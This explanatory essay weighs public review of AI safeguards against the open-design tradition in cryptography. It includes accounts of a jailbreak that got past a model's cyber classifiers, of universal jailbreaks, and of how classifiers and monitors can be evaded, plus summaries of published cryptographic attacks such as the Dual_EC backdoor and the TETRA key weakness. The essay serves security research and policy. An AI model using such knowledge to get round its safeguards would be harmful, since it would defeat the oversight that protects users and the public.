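# Public review of AI safety and security mechanisms before deployment

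## What public review before deployment means

Public review before deployment means publishing a security mechanism and letting anyone try to defeat it before people depend on it. Cryptographers have chosen major ciphers this way since the late 1990s. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now build mechanisms that must also withstand determined attackers, and it is an open question how much of this practice they should adopt.

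The public had three years and three months to look for flaws in the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher used across most of the internet, before it became a standard. According to *AES Development*, a history by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the institute called for designs in September 1997 and presented fifteen candidates on August 20, 1998. Cryptographers around the world tried to break them during two rounds of comment. NIST chose Rijndael, a Belgian design, in October 2000 and issued it as a standard on November 26, 2001.

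The AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch conversations and block requests for help with cyberattacks. Three days later, the US government put export controls on the model after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past the safeguards. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it could not check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. It trained a new classifier and restored access on July 1. Anthropic has since described in detail what the classifiers block, but not how it built them. It has described a general design for such classifiers in a research paper. In that design, a probe that uses little compute screens all traffic by examining the model's internal activity, and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier.

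The contrast is smaller than the dates suggest. Outsiders had tested Fable 5 before its release. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* mentions over 1,000 hours of external red-teaming (attacks by testers working for the defender's benefit). Anthropic also maintains that the Amazon technique exposed little, since every other model it tried, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the single exploit in the report. That is the company's assessment of its own product, and even if it is correct, the procedures still differed. People began using the cipher only after the attackers had finished, whereas the classifier's most consequential critics arrived in the same week as its users.

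### Kinds of safety mechanism

A safety mechanism is a part of an AI system, its hardware or its surroundings that is meant to prevent harm or misuse. Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline dangerous requests. Input and output classifiers are separate models that check user requests and the main model's answers, and can block either. Watermarks are faint statistical patterns that developers add to generated text, images or sound so that a detector can recognise them later. Provenance marks are signed records of a file's origin that stay attached to the file. On-chip controls are functions in a processor or its firmware that limit or report how the owner uses it, for instance by confirming which country the chip is in. Confidential computing runs software in a sealed region of a processor that even the machine's operator cannot read, and lets the processor certify which program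 is running there. Developers can pair that certificate with a transparency log, a public, append-only record that lets outsiders check which software version is running.

"Safeguard" is a narrower term than "mechanism". It covers only mechanisms that limit what users can get a deployed model to do, such as refusal training and classifiers. A watermark is not a safeguard in this sense because it doesn't prevent anyone from generating content.

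Developers usually combine several mechanisms. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the preparations for a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, lists trained refusals, classifiers, and offline detection of misuse. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT‑5.6 Sol. (A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards.) The other mechanisms have to deal with the requests Astra doesn't refuse. OpenAI also reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Reviewing a mechanism means checking whether it works, and the refusal rate is evidence of that. The ExploitBench score measures Astra's hacking ability, so it only indicates how serious a failure of the mechanisms could be.

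### Kerckhoffs's principle and the key

The cryptographers' habit goes back to 1883, when the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, by Petitcolas, gives the modern wording, in which security depends only on the choice of keys and everything else, including the algorithm, is treated as public knowledge.

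Kerckhoffs had a practical reason for his objection. He used "secret" to mean the tables, codebooks and machines of a cipher, not its key. An army that relies on a secret codebook has to give copies to many officers, and the enemy may capture one in any skirmish. So the army of his day in effect kept ciphers for its commanders in chief. Kerckhoffs wanted a key that correspondents could remember without notes and change whenever they liked, so that if they lost it, they would have to replace only the key and not the whole system.

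The mathematician Claude Shannon formalized the idea in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He defined a cipher as a family of reversible transformations, T₁ to Tₘ, and the key as the index that picks one of them. With key *i*, the sender turns the message M into the cryptogram E = TᵢM, and the receiver, who has the same key, recovers M = Tᵢ⁻¹E. Shannon assumed that the enemy knows the entire family and the probability of each key, but not *i*. His phrase for this assumption, "the enemy knows the system being used", is now called Shannon's maxim. Under this assumption, a cipher with only one possible key offers no secrecy, however ingenious it is, because the enemy knows as much as the receiver.

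Shannon assumed that the enemy knows the system. He considered this assumption pessimistic, and hence safe, but also realistic in the long run, because a designer must expect the system to be discovered eventually. The same mathematics applies when the enemy does not know the system, which may often be the case. If an interceptor is unsure which of three cipher types the sender used, the analyst can treat that choice as part of the key.

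A cipher with many possible keys can still be insecure, and outside attackers can find weaknesses that a designer who only counted keys would miss. A simple substitution cipher, which swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, has 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10²⁶. Kerckhoffs showed how to read such a cipher in French without the key by assuming the most common symbol stands for E, guessing the shortest words, and using each solved letter to find others. Shannon calculated that about 30 letters of English are enough to leave essentially one solution.

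Cryptanalysis is the search for ways to defeat a design with less effort than its designers claim is needed. Kerckhoffs thought the French army had neglected it, and he blamed the lack of serious work on deciphering for the misplaced trust in the army's ciphers. As evidence, he described an encrypted dispatch that reached the war ministry while the head of the cipher office was away. An officer without the key read it in a few hours.

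Kerckhoffs's principle allows an army to keep a cipher's design secret, as long as exposing it would do no damage. Building a mechanism to meet that standard is open design, and public review goes further by publishing the design. The two go together because a designer who does not rely on secrecy loses little by publishing, and gains the work of everyone who tries to attack the design. Kerckhoffs wanted a system that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy. It is harder to say whether an AI classifier contains any equivalent of a cipher's secret key.

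### Four choices in any review

Whoever sets up a review has to decide what to disclose, who may examine the mechanism and when, and what happens if a reviewer finds a way to break it. Most existing arrangements are internal testing, appointed review or public review. In appointed review, the developer or a government selects outside reviewers, who usually work under confidentiality. Public review is open to anyone and is based on a published design, published code or test access. The table shows the usual pattern for each type, though individual cases differ.

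| | Internal testing | Appointed review | Public review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the owner discloses | In principle everything, to staff | Whatever the owner grants, often more than the public sees | A design, code, or access for testing |
| Who may look | Employees | Selected outsiders | Anyone |
| When they look | From the first prototype on | Mostly shortly before launch, sometimes earlier or later | Before adoption, as with AES, or only after launch |
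| What a break triggers | A fix, if the owner wants one | A private report, then a fix | A finding that others can check and that the owner has to answer in the open |

A reviewer's access level is how much of the system they can see. At the lowest level, a reviewer can only send queries and read the replies. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes much deeper access for two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Their testers worked with prototypes of the safeguard classifiers before launch and with unprotected versions of the model. They also had documents on the safeguards' architecture, lists of known weaknesses, and the classifiers' live scores for each attempted attack. With the scores, a tester can tell whether a failed attack came close to succeeding.

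By contrast, OpenAI released a set of safety classifiers in 2025 along with their weights, the internal settings that a model acquires in training, so that anyone could study them at the highest access level. David Krueger, an AI safety professor at Mila, told Fortune (2025) that this would help attackers as well as defenders and make it easier to develop ways around the classifiers. His worry is about disclosure, so it would apply equally to a leaked design.

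Opening a review to more people does not mean giving them more access. Anthropic's government testers saw far more than a member of the public could, but there were few of them. A bug bounty, which offers to pay outsiders for flaws they report, tends to involve many people with little more than query access. Anthropic found that public bounties bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams can find subtle weaknesses that take deep technical knowledge to see. A bounty open to everyone counts as a shallow form of public review, even if the design stays private.

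The response to a weakness depends on whether it is found before or after deployment. During the AES process, a serious weakness could rule out a candidate without any bank or ministry having to replace anything. After launch, the same weakness would have to be fixed while users waited. The same reviewers can work at both stages, as Anthropic's government testers did when they found weaknesses in the classifiers before and after deployment.

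The last choice is how to act on what reviewers find, and people tend to make it late, if at all. NIST had a procedure ready, in which it collected comments, weighed them, and narrowed the field. Fable 5 was suspended worldwide over a bypass that its developer considered minor, and Anthropic observed afterwards that governments had no agreed standard for when to act. The company has since drafted a severity scale with partners including Amazon. The scale rates a jailbreak from 0 to 4 based on how much it lets an attacker do beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to find and to turn into an attack. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 regardless of the other factors. Anthropic notes that a jailbreak that led a model to the Log4Shell software flaw would therefore have been serious in December 2021 but would score 0 now, because every scanner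 detects the flaw.

### Breaks and how people report them

Cryptographers use "break" in a stricter sense than the severity scale does. They mean a demonstrated failure of a specific security claim, even if the attack is impractical. Suppose a designer claims that nobody can defeat a cipher with a 128-bit key faster than by trying all 2¹²⁸ keys, and someone publishes a method that takes 2¹²⁰ steps. Nobody can carry out that many steps, but the method is still a break because it is 256 times faster than trying every key. Cryptographers will want to know whether the method can be improved.

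Reviewers can apply that definition only if the developer has made a claim to test. Anthropic had said that outside testing found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, a single technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Amazon's method was narrow, so it did not contradict this. It did get the model to do something the classifiers should have stopped, which would be a break if Anthropic had claimed that they stop everything they target. Anthropic never promised that, and it considers a fully jailbreak-proof model probably impossible. A safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, would help because the developer commits in writing to claims that a reviewer can try to falsify.

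A flaw's lifetime is the time from its introduction to its public discovery. Anthropic publicly described the Fable 5 bypass on June 30, so its lifetime was at most three weeks, counted from launch. A short lifetime can mean that reviewers are good or that the flaw was easy to find, and one case is not enough to tell which. Lifetimes also exclude flaws that nobody has found yet.

Someone who finds a flaw also has to decide whom to tell first. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the owner, allows an agreed time for repairs, and then publishes. While OpenAI was testing Astra, the model found and used two zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's maintainers. In September 2026, OpenAI was disclosing both to the maintainers. Delaying publication protects users who cannot fix the software themselves, but it also leaves the people at risk temporarily unaware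 of a flaw that the owner and finder know about.

### Flaws in the design and flaws in the implementation

A cipher has a design flaw if the steps it specifies are weak, because every product that follows them is then weak too. An implementation flaw belongs to a particular program or chip. For example, a programmer may get a step wrong, or a chip may compute every step correctly but leak the key through the time each one takes. NIST addressed the two separately. Public attempts to break the ciphers came first and dealt mainly with their designs. After the standard was published, a separate programme began testing whether products conformed to it, and by 2020 it had validated more than 5,700 implementations. Conformance shows only that a product follows the standard, so a conforming product can still leak its key.

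The line between design flaws and implementation errors is harder to draw for a trained classifier. Its developers choose the architecture and training data, but training produces the weights, and nobody writes down the rule the classifier ends up following. So there is often no specification for judging whether a particular miss is an implementation error. Still, Anthropic patched some of the flaws its government testers found, but restructured its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak because the underlying weakness extended to a whole class of attacks. A reader of a published design might spot a weakness of that sort. To find a blind spot in a particular trained classifier, a reviewer needs to be able to query it, and access to its weights would help further.

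## The arguments for and against opening a mechanism to outsiders

Publishing how a mechanism works helps both people who want to repair it and people who want to defeat it. The arguments for and against opening it to outsiders are mostly about which group gains more. Computer scientists and lawyers have worked on that question since the 1970s, mainly for ciphers and ordinary software, and their answers apply only partly to AI.

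### The case for open design

The classic argument for openness in computing is in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. It sets out eight principles for mechanisms that control which users and programs can reach which data. One of them is open design, for which the paper gives three reasons. First, if a mechanism depends on a key or password rather than on attackers' ignorance, many reviewers can examine it without weakening it. Second, sceptical users can check that it is good enough for their own purposes. Third, nobody can realistically keep a design secret once the system is widely distributed.

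The last reason applies to some AI mechanisms much more than to others. Anyone who buys a chip can take it apart, so the design of an on-chip control will probably become public. A classifier on a developer's own servers is easier to hide, because customers see only its decisions.

Saltzer and Schroeder also explained why somebody has to look for flaws deliberately. Security is a negative requirement because the designer has to show that no unauthorised route exists, and normal use won't reveal such routes because normal users don't try them. A mistake in a mechanism that works by granting permission usually locks out someone entitled to enter, who then complains, whereas a mistake in one that works by exclusion lets someone in and may go unnoticed. Refusal training and classifiers work by exclusion. A biology student whose homework question gets blocked may well tell the developer, but a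 would-be poisoner who gets an answer will not. A developer that waits for complaints will therefore hear mostly about its harmless errors.

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) apply this reasoning to AI in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*. They begin by conceding that a designer who builds in every good protection and then hides the design may slow attackers down, since attackers must first work out what they are attacking. But they oppose secrecy as the main defence. They think it creates a false sense of security, and that decades of experience show it also leads to weaker designs. Hiding a flawed system doesn't remove the flaw, whereas a published attack teaches other designers what to avoid.

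Advocates of outside review use anonymisation as their main example. Organisations used to remove identifying details from sensitive records and then publish them, including census data, Netflix viewing histories and student records. Some experts doubted that this protected anyone, but practice changed only after researchers identified people in the published data. By then nobody could take the data back. The same attacks would have done far more good before publication, so the example supports early review in particular. Researchers also learned to make better claims about privacy, and went on to develop differential privacy, a mathematical framework for reasoning precisely about certain re-identification risks.

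None of this happens unless people examine the mechanism. Hall and colleagues cite the security writer Bruce Schneier's observation that open source code is safer only if people study it and its developers fix bugs promptly. The amount of scrutiny therefore matters, and there is a simple model for working out how much.

### Anderson's equivalence result

Under idealised conditions, openness makes no difference to security. The Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson derived this in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* from reliability growth theory, which engineers use to predict how software improves with testing.

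Imagine that testers try inputs at random and that the owner fixes each flaw as soon as it appears. A flaw that turns up ε times per hour of testing is still present after t hours with probability e^(−εt), so it adds ε·e^(−εt) to the expected failure rate. The easy flaws have almost certainly gone by then, and the most obscure ones hardly ever cause a failure. Most of the remaining trouble comes from flaws that take roughly t hours to find. Anderson shows that in a large system the initial density of flaws at rate ε is about K/ε over the range that matters, where K depends on the quality of the original work. Adding up all the flaws gives:

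failure rate ≈ ∫ (K/ε) · ε · e^(−εt) dε = K ∫ e^(−εt) dε = K/t

Doubling the testing therefore halves the failure rate. This fits safety engineers' long-standing observation that a complex system needs at least 100,000 hours of testing to run for 100,000 hours between failures.

Suppose testers get the design and this lets them find flaws λ times as fast. (Anderson cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for mature software.) In t hours they do the equivalent of λt hours of blind testing, which would cut the failure rate to K/(λt). But attackers can read the same design and also search λ times as fast, so they find failures at a rate of λ × K/(λt) = K/t. If the design stays secret, testers and attackers both work blind, and the rate is also K/t.

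That result assumes equal amounts of testing, but the usual reason for opening a design is to get more testing. Anderson doesn't extend the result to this case, but if outsiders add T hours of review before release to the t hours already done, the failure rate at launch is K/(t+T). With t = 1,000 and T = 3,000, the rate falls from K/1,000 to K/4,000, so an attacker needs four times as long on average to find a way in. Another 3,000 hours would lower it only to K/7,000.

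A developer can also give its own testers the full design and the public nothing. In that case λ doesn't cancel, because only the defenders have the advantage, and the failure rate is K/(λt). With λ = 4 and no outside review, that is K/4,000, exactly what 3,000 hours of public review achieved. In this model, publishing pays only if it attracts more than (λ − 1)t hours of extra testing. That puts a number on the concession by Hall and colleagues. The secret design has a weakness that the public one lacks, though. If it leaks, attackers speed up by a factor of four and the rate jumps to K/1,000, while the rate for the published design stays where it was. (Appointed review is an attempt to get the extra testing without giving up the secrecy.)

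Anderson states four assumptions behind the equivalence: there are enough flaws for statistics to work, the flaws are independent and alike, testers find them at random, and the owner fixes them immediately. He then lists more than a dozen ways real systems depart from this ideal, several of which matter for AI safeguards.

Flaws are often related. For about twenty years, banks relied on special processors to protect cash-machine PINs, which got little attention outside the payment industry. After researchers published the first attacks on these processors in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. A universal jailbreak is similar. When flaws are related, the smooth curve K/t is a poor guide, because a system can look reliable for years and then fail all at once.

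Owners are often slow to fix reported flaws. According to one study that Anderson cites, IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time someone reported them. He also recalls a vendor that spent the whole grace period before publication arguing about which department was to blame. Until a flaw is fixed, disclosing it helps attackers and may not help users.

Different testers also find different bugs, which favours opening a mechanism to outsiders. Software that seems very reliable after one person has tested it for a long time may quickly show several bugs when a second person tries it. Hostile testers are better still. When Sky TV encrypted the channel that carried *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, students in Germany had no legal way to watch it, so they worked hard to break the encryption. An hour of testing by someone that motivated could be worth many hours of routine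 testing by staff, in which case K/(t+T) understates the value of outside review.

The case for review is weakest when a system has a very large number of rare flaws. Anderson's example has a million flaws, each of which appears once in a billion hours. Together they cause a failure every 1,000 hours, so an attacker needs about that long to find one. A defender who searches for a million hours has only about a 0.1% chance of finding that particular flaw first. Eric Rescorla, another security researcher, concluded that disclosing and fixing such flaws may do net harm, because patched systems barely improve and unpatched ones become trivial to attack. A language model that accepts any text might be such a system, but this is a guess, because the data behind this model of flaws came from conventional software. If it is right, reviewers should look for weaknesses that allow whole classes of attack,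 because collecting individual bad prompts would hardly change the failure rate.

### Who learns more from a disclosure

Anderson's model assumes that attackers and defenders are equally able to use what they learn. The legal scholar Peter Swire asked when that assumption fails. He thought the programmers' saying that there is no security through obscurity and the soldiers' saying that loose lips sink ships could each be right in its own setting.

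The 2004 article *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, as summarized by Cybersecurity Wiki, sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. In the open source case, disclosure helps defenders a great deal and tells attackers little that they couldn't find out anyway. In the military case, it helps attackers and does little for defenders, who already have a chain of command to tell them what to do. Sometimes disclosure helps both sides a lot, and sometimes it hardly matters to either because the information is already public.

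Hiding how a mechanism works protects it less when attackers can try repeatedly and learn from each attempt. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, imagines a pit on a garden path, covered with leaves and with a sharpened stake at the bottom. It may stop the first intruder, but that intruder's friends will walk round it. Attackers can easily probe firewalls, packaged software and ciphers again and again, so hidden traps in them soon stop working. Hidden cameras are different, because an intruder can come back many times without learning where they are. A defender can also restore surprise by filling in old pits and digging new ones at random.

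Swire argues that secrecy helps a defense less when attackers can learn from repeated attempts. Most safeguards on a public AI service allow this kind of learning. When a classifier blocks a request, the user can see that and try again with different wording. Offline monitoring, where the developer looks for misuse in past conversations, gives attackers less feedback. By Swire's reasoning, a developer loses less by publishing how its blocking classifier works than by publishing what its offline monitoring looks for. If the developer bans accounts after a few suspicious attempts, repeated testing becomes harder and secrecy stays useful for longer.

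Swire also thought disclosure was most useful when many third parties need to protect themselves and nobody can inform them without also informing attackers. By that test, disclosure looks less useful for a hosted safeguard, as in the military case, because a single company runs it and a private report may be enough to get it repaired. But other companies with similar classifiers would learn about the flaw only if someone told them, and publication is the simplest way to do that.

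Swire's critics attacked his comparison with physical security. Aitel (2004) pointed out that people can tell whether someone stole their chair today, but not whether someone broke into their computer. This objection is fair, but if anything it strengthens the case for outside testing, because defenders can't learn from attacks they don't notice. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) praised the article but called its model only semi-mathematical, since the variables take the values "high" and "low". Without numbers, the model can't settle close cases, but it helps show what a developer would have to demonstrate to justify secrecy. That is useful because, as Swire argued, government agencies and companies with market power tend to hide more than is good for society.

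The best-known argument that AI differs from software on this point is in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), written after OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, a text generator, for fear of misuse. Many critics of the delay borrowed their arguments from the debate over disclosing software flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe thought those arguments worked for software for reasons particular to software: programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to everyone. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw even if no one discloses it.

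Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI misuse often exploits social habits that nobody can patch. For example, criminals once used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This worked because people recognise one another by voice, a habit nobody wants them to give up. Tools for detecting AI output are only a partial answer, because attackers can use a detector to improve their attacks. The team that built Grover, a generator of fake news, found that when it used a detector to filter Grover's articles, those that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector was further trained on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

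Shevlane and Dafoe were mainly concerned with research that gives people new abilities, which is different from publishing a safety mechanism. Some factors in their framework favour opening such a mechanism to outsiders. One is whether a single party can impose a fix centrally. The developer of a hosted classifier can, much as the owner of a website can change its code. Fixes are harder to impose on on-chip controls, because customers already have the chips. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a comparable problem with locks. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and he knew of no simple and completely effective remedy short of giving up master keys.

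The Grover result is harder to answer because it is about a defensive tool. It suggests that attackers could practise against a published classifier in private until they found something it missed. But developers can choose what to publish. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that a scientific idea mostly helps skilled attackers who could not have had the idea themselves, while code helps less skilled attackers and trained weights help those who can't afford the training. A developer that describes its classifier's design but withholds the weights helps attackers much less than one that releases both.

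Hall and colleagues answer worries about misuse more generally by drawing a parallel with security research. Security researchers have long defended work on encrypted messaging and on Tor, a tool for anonymous browsing, even though criminals use both, because the same functions protect dissidents and journalists and because researchers learn to limit the harm by studying the tools. Hall and colleagues call the parallel limited. It is weakest for a method of defeating a classifier, which protects hardly anyone until the developer uses it to repair the classifier.

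### How far the comparison with ciphers holds

Saltzer and Schroeder's first argument for open design relies on a key that users can keep secret and easily replace. A learned safeguard has no equivalent part. Its weights come closest, since a developer could keep them secret while publishing the architecture and training method. But the weights also determine how the safeguard behaves, so the developer can't pick them at random and has to train again to replace them. Training on the same data may bring back the same blind spots. Attackers also learn something about the weights from every reply. The argument applies much better to an on-chip control that signs its reports with a cryptographic key, because its maker can publish everything except the key.

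Cryptographers also know what counts as a break. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the example of a four-letter password, which an attacker can find in at most 26⁴ = 456,976 attempts. They warned that many mechanisms allow no such calculation, because attackers look for a mistake in the implementation instead of trying every possibility. With a classifier, the line between harmful and harmless requests is partly a matter of judgement, so reviewers and the developer may disagree about whether a bad answer is a break.

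Hall and colleagues recommend that developers publish a threat model, a statement of which attacks a system should withstand and which it need not. Anyone who thinks of an attack could then check whether it is in scope. They find that AI researchers have made progress on specifying the attacks a system should withstand, but much less on specifying those it need not. Developers could fix this, and the history of anonymisation suggests that attacks help people write better claims. A vague claim is therefore a poor reason to postpone review, though it makes the results harder to interpret.

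There may be a limit to what any reviewer can claim about a filter. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some models there are harmful prompts that no filter with much less computing power than the model can reliably tell apart from harmless ones. Developers prefer filters of this kind because they need little enough computing power to run on every request. Reviewers should therefore not expect to certify that a small filter stops everything, although the result doesn't show that any filter now in use has this weakness or that an attacker could find it. They can still certify that people with certain skills and access attacked the filter for a certain time, and what those people found.

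Classifiers can also be hard to repair. Retraining a classifier against one attack may leave related attacks open or make it block more innocent questions. Hall and colleagues mention AI researcher Sam Marks's suggestion that AI resembles biosecurity more than computer security, because its vulnerabilities are similarly hard to fix. Biologists are more cautious about publishing for that reason. The difficulty of repair is a reason to look for flaws before launch, and a reason not to publish them once people depend on the safeguard.

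Explaining a safeguard can also be dangerous. A full account of a classifier that guards against biological weapons would include examples of what it is supposed to block, whereas a full account of a cipher teaches nobody how to do anything harmful. Without those examples the account is incomplete, because, as Hall and colleagues note, a trained model's behaviour is inseparable from its training data. They raise the related problem that people can game a system once they know which measures it was trained to optimise. Hall and colleagues know of no good analogue for this problem in security research. A developer can publish the architecture and hold back the sensitive examples, but outsiders then can't review the whole system it deploys.

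### The objection from time

Public review of a cipher takes years, and AI developers replace their models within months. By the time outsiders had finished reviewing a safeguard, the model it was built for might be out of service. If the new safeguard is better than the old one, waiting also leaves users with weaker protection in the meantime.

Hall and colleagues answer that computer security used to move faster too. Its practitioners slowed down after seeing what happened to systems built quickly and examined too little, and they came to see the delays as worthwhile. This example shows that a whole field can change its expectations, but it is less help to a single developer that would lose customers by waiting alone. Hall and colleagues also accept that security never experienced a pace comparable to AI's. Anderson explains that a company would hesitate to wait because software markets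 tend to reward whoever establishes a lead, so firms ship as soon as a product is good enough and may fix only enough bugs to keep up with competitors.

A more promising reply is that outsiders can review the mechanism instead of the model. If a developer uses the same classifier design, watermark or on-chip control for several generations of models, outsiders can review it once and their findings remain useful. This works best for mechanisms that barely interact with the model. A chip's location check, for example, doesn't depend on which model the chip is running.

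This reply works less well for learned safeguards, because the developer may keep the design but train new weights. Anderson's formula gives a rough idea of how much of the benefit of outside review is lost. Suppose half of K comes from flaws in the design and half from flaws in the particular weights. The first model gets 1,000 hours of internal testing and 3,000 hours of outside review. For the second model, the developer retrains the classifier and tests it internally for another 1,000 hours. The design has then had 5,000 hours of testing but the new weights only 1,000, so the failure rate is (K/2)/5,000 + (K/2)/1,000 = 0.6 × K/1,000. Without the outside review, the design would have had 2,000 hours, and the rate would be 0.75 × K/1,000. The review therefore cuts the second model's failure rate by only a fifth, compared with three quarters for the first. The equal split is invented, and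 a larger share of design flaws would make the reply stronger.

Some safeguards depend closely on the model. The probe in Anthropic's published classifier design monitors the main model's internal activity, so a new model needs a newly trained probe. A more capable model can also make an unchanged classifier less effective, for instance if the model can decode a disguised request that the classifier can't. Reviewers would then have to test the two together again, even if they had found nothing wrong with the classifier the first time.

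Reuse also means that more people depend on the same part. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to share as little mechanism as possible between users, partly because a shared mechanism has to satisfy all of them. If several AI companies adopted one classifier design, reviewers could concentrate on it, but a flaw they missed could expose all the companies at once.

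## How long flaws in trusted standards and software went unnoticed

Anderson's formula relates failures to hours of testing, but it doesn't show how much testing a real mechanism gets. The history of trusted standards gives some idea. Serious flaws survived in several of them for more than twenty years, and in most cases anyone could have read the design.

### Seven standards

In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that lets two users, Alice and Bob, confirm each other's identity in three messages. Alice sends Bob her name and a random number, encrypted so that only Bob can read them. Bob replies with her number and one of his own, encrypted for Alice, and she proves who she is by sending his number back. In 1995 Gavin Lowe found a flaw that researchers had missed for seventeen years, though some had studied the protocol with formal logic. If Alice ever contacts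 a dishonest user, that user can re-encrypt her first message for Bob and pass Bob's reply to her. Alice decrypts the reply and returns Bob's number to the dishonest user, who sends it to Bob. Bob then believes he is talking to Alice. Adding Bob's name to the second message stops the attack.

WPA2 has protected most Wi-Fi networks since 2004. In 2005, researchers proved mathematically that its handshake, the exchange that sets up a fresh key, was secure. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could replay one message of the handshake and make a device install the same key twice. The device then restarted its counter and encrypted new data with values it had already used. The proof correctly showed that the key stayed secret, but it didn't cover when a device installs the key.

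RADIUS, first publicly specified in 1997, is the protocol that routers and other network equipment use to check logins with a central server. In 2024, Sharon Goldberg and colleagues showed that an attacker positioned between the equipment and the server could turn the server's refusal into an acceptance, because the protocol authenticates replies with the hash function MD5. Cryptographers had known since 2004 that MD5 was broken, but nobody had published a way to use this against RADIUS.

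Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST standardised in 2006, had the shortest flaw lifetime of the seven, with public review finding the flaw within about a year. The generator relies on two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. In each round it picks a secret number r, outputs most of the digits of rQ, and uses rP as its next internal state. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed out in 2007 that anyone who knows a number d with P = dQ can multiply the output by d, obtain rP, and predict everything that follows. The attacker has to guess only the 16 bits missing from the output, which takes at most 65,536 attempts. Whoever chose the points could have known d, though Shumow and Ferguson didn't accuse NIST of planting a backdoor. People went on using the standard for another six years. NIST advised against it only in September 2013, after news reports based on documents leaked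 by Edward Snowden.

From 1998, second-generation mobile networks used a cipher called GEA-1 to encrypt data traffic. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) kept its design secret. Christof Beierle and colleagues got the design from an anonymous source and reported in 2021 that the cipher's 64-bit key gave only 40 bits of security. They tested random variants of the design and found the weakness so unlikely to arise by chance that they concluded it was deliberate.

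The remaining two are TETRA, a police radio system that Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels reverse-engineered in *All cops are broadcasting* (2023), and OCB2, an encryption mode that Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu broke in 2018.

| Standard | Introduced | Flaw published | Lifetime | Was the design public? | Who published the flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Needham–Schroeder public-key protocol | 1978 | 1995 | 17 years | Yes | Lowe |
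| TETRA | 1995 | 2023 | 28 years | Protocol mostly, ciphers no | Meijer and colleagues |
| RADIUS | 1997 | 2024 | 27 years | Yes | Goldberg and colleagues |
| GEA-1 | 1998 | 2021 | 23 years | No | Beierle and colleagues |
| WPA2 | 2004 | 2017 | 13 years | Yes | Vanhoef and Piessens |
| OCB2 | 2004 | 2018 | 14 years | Yes | Inoue and Minematsu |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | 2006 | 2007 | 1 year | Yes, but not how its constants were chosen | Shumow and Ferguson |

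Flaws in the two standards with secret ciphers went unnoticed for 25.5 years on average, against 14.4 for the five public ones. This difference is weak evidence, since there are only seven cases and they are well known because they failed. The starting dates are also debatable. The RADIUS flaw lasted 27 years counting from the specification but only 20 from the first collisions in MD5, and the OCB2 flaw lasted 14 years from publication but 9 from adoption as an international standard. The individual cases are more informative than the averages.

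### TETRA

ETSI standardised TETRA in 1995. According to Critical Comms' *Midnight Blue discovers more TETRA vulnerabilities* (2025), it is now the most widely used police radio system. Armies, railways, pipeline operators and electricity companies also use it, and some of them use it to send commands to equipment.

Most of the TETRA specification was public from the start, but four ciphers (TEA1 to TEA4) and the authentication algorithms were secret. Manufacturers that wanted them had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and protect their radios against reverse engineering. TEA2 was for emergency services in Europe, TEA3 for those elsewhere, and TEA1 and TEA4 for general use.

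Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, of the Dutch security consultancy Midnight Blue, bought an ordinary Motorola radio and found a bug that let them run their own code on it. The ciphers were stored in a sealed part of the chip, encrypted with AES. The researchers measured tiny differences in how long the chip took to decrypt, worked out the key from those, and read the ciphers without having to break AES itself. The work took skill, but anyone could buy the equipment, and manufacturers had shipped millions of such radios. An intelligence service could have done the same, or stolen the documents.

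The worst flaw Meijer and colleagues found was in TEA1. It takes an 80-bit key, as advertised, but compresses it to 32 bits before encrypting. An eavesdropper therefore has to try at most 2³² keys, about 4.3 billion. The researchers did this in 52 seconds on a single consumer graphics card. At the same speed, trying every 80-bit key would take 2⁴⁸ times as long, or roughly 460 million years.

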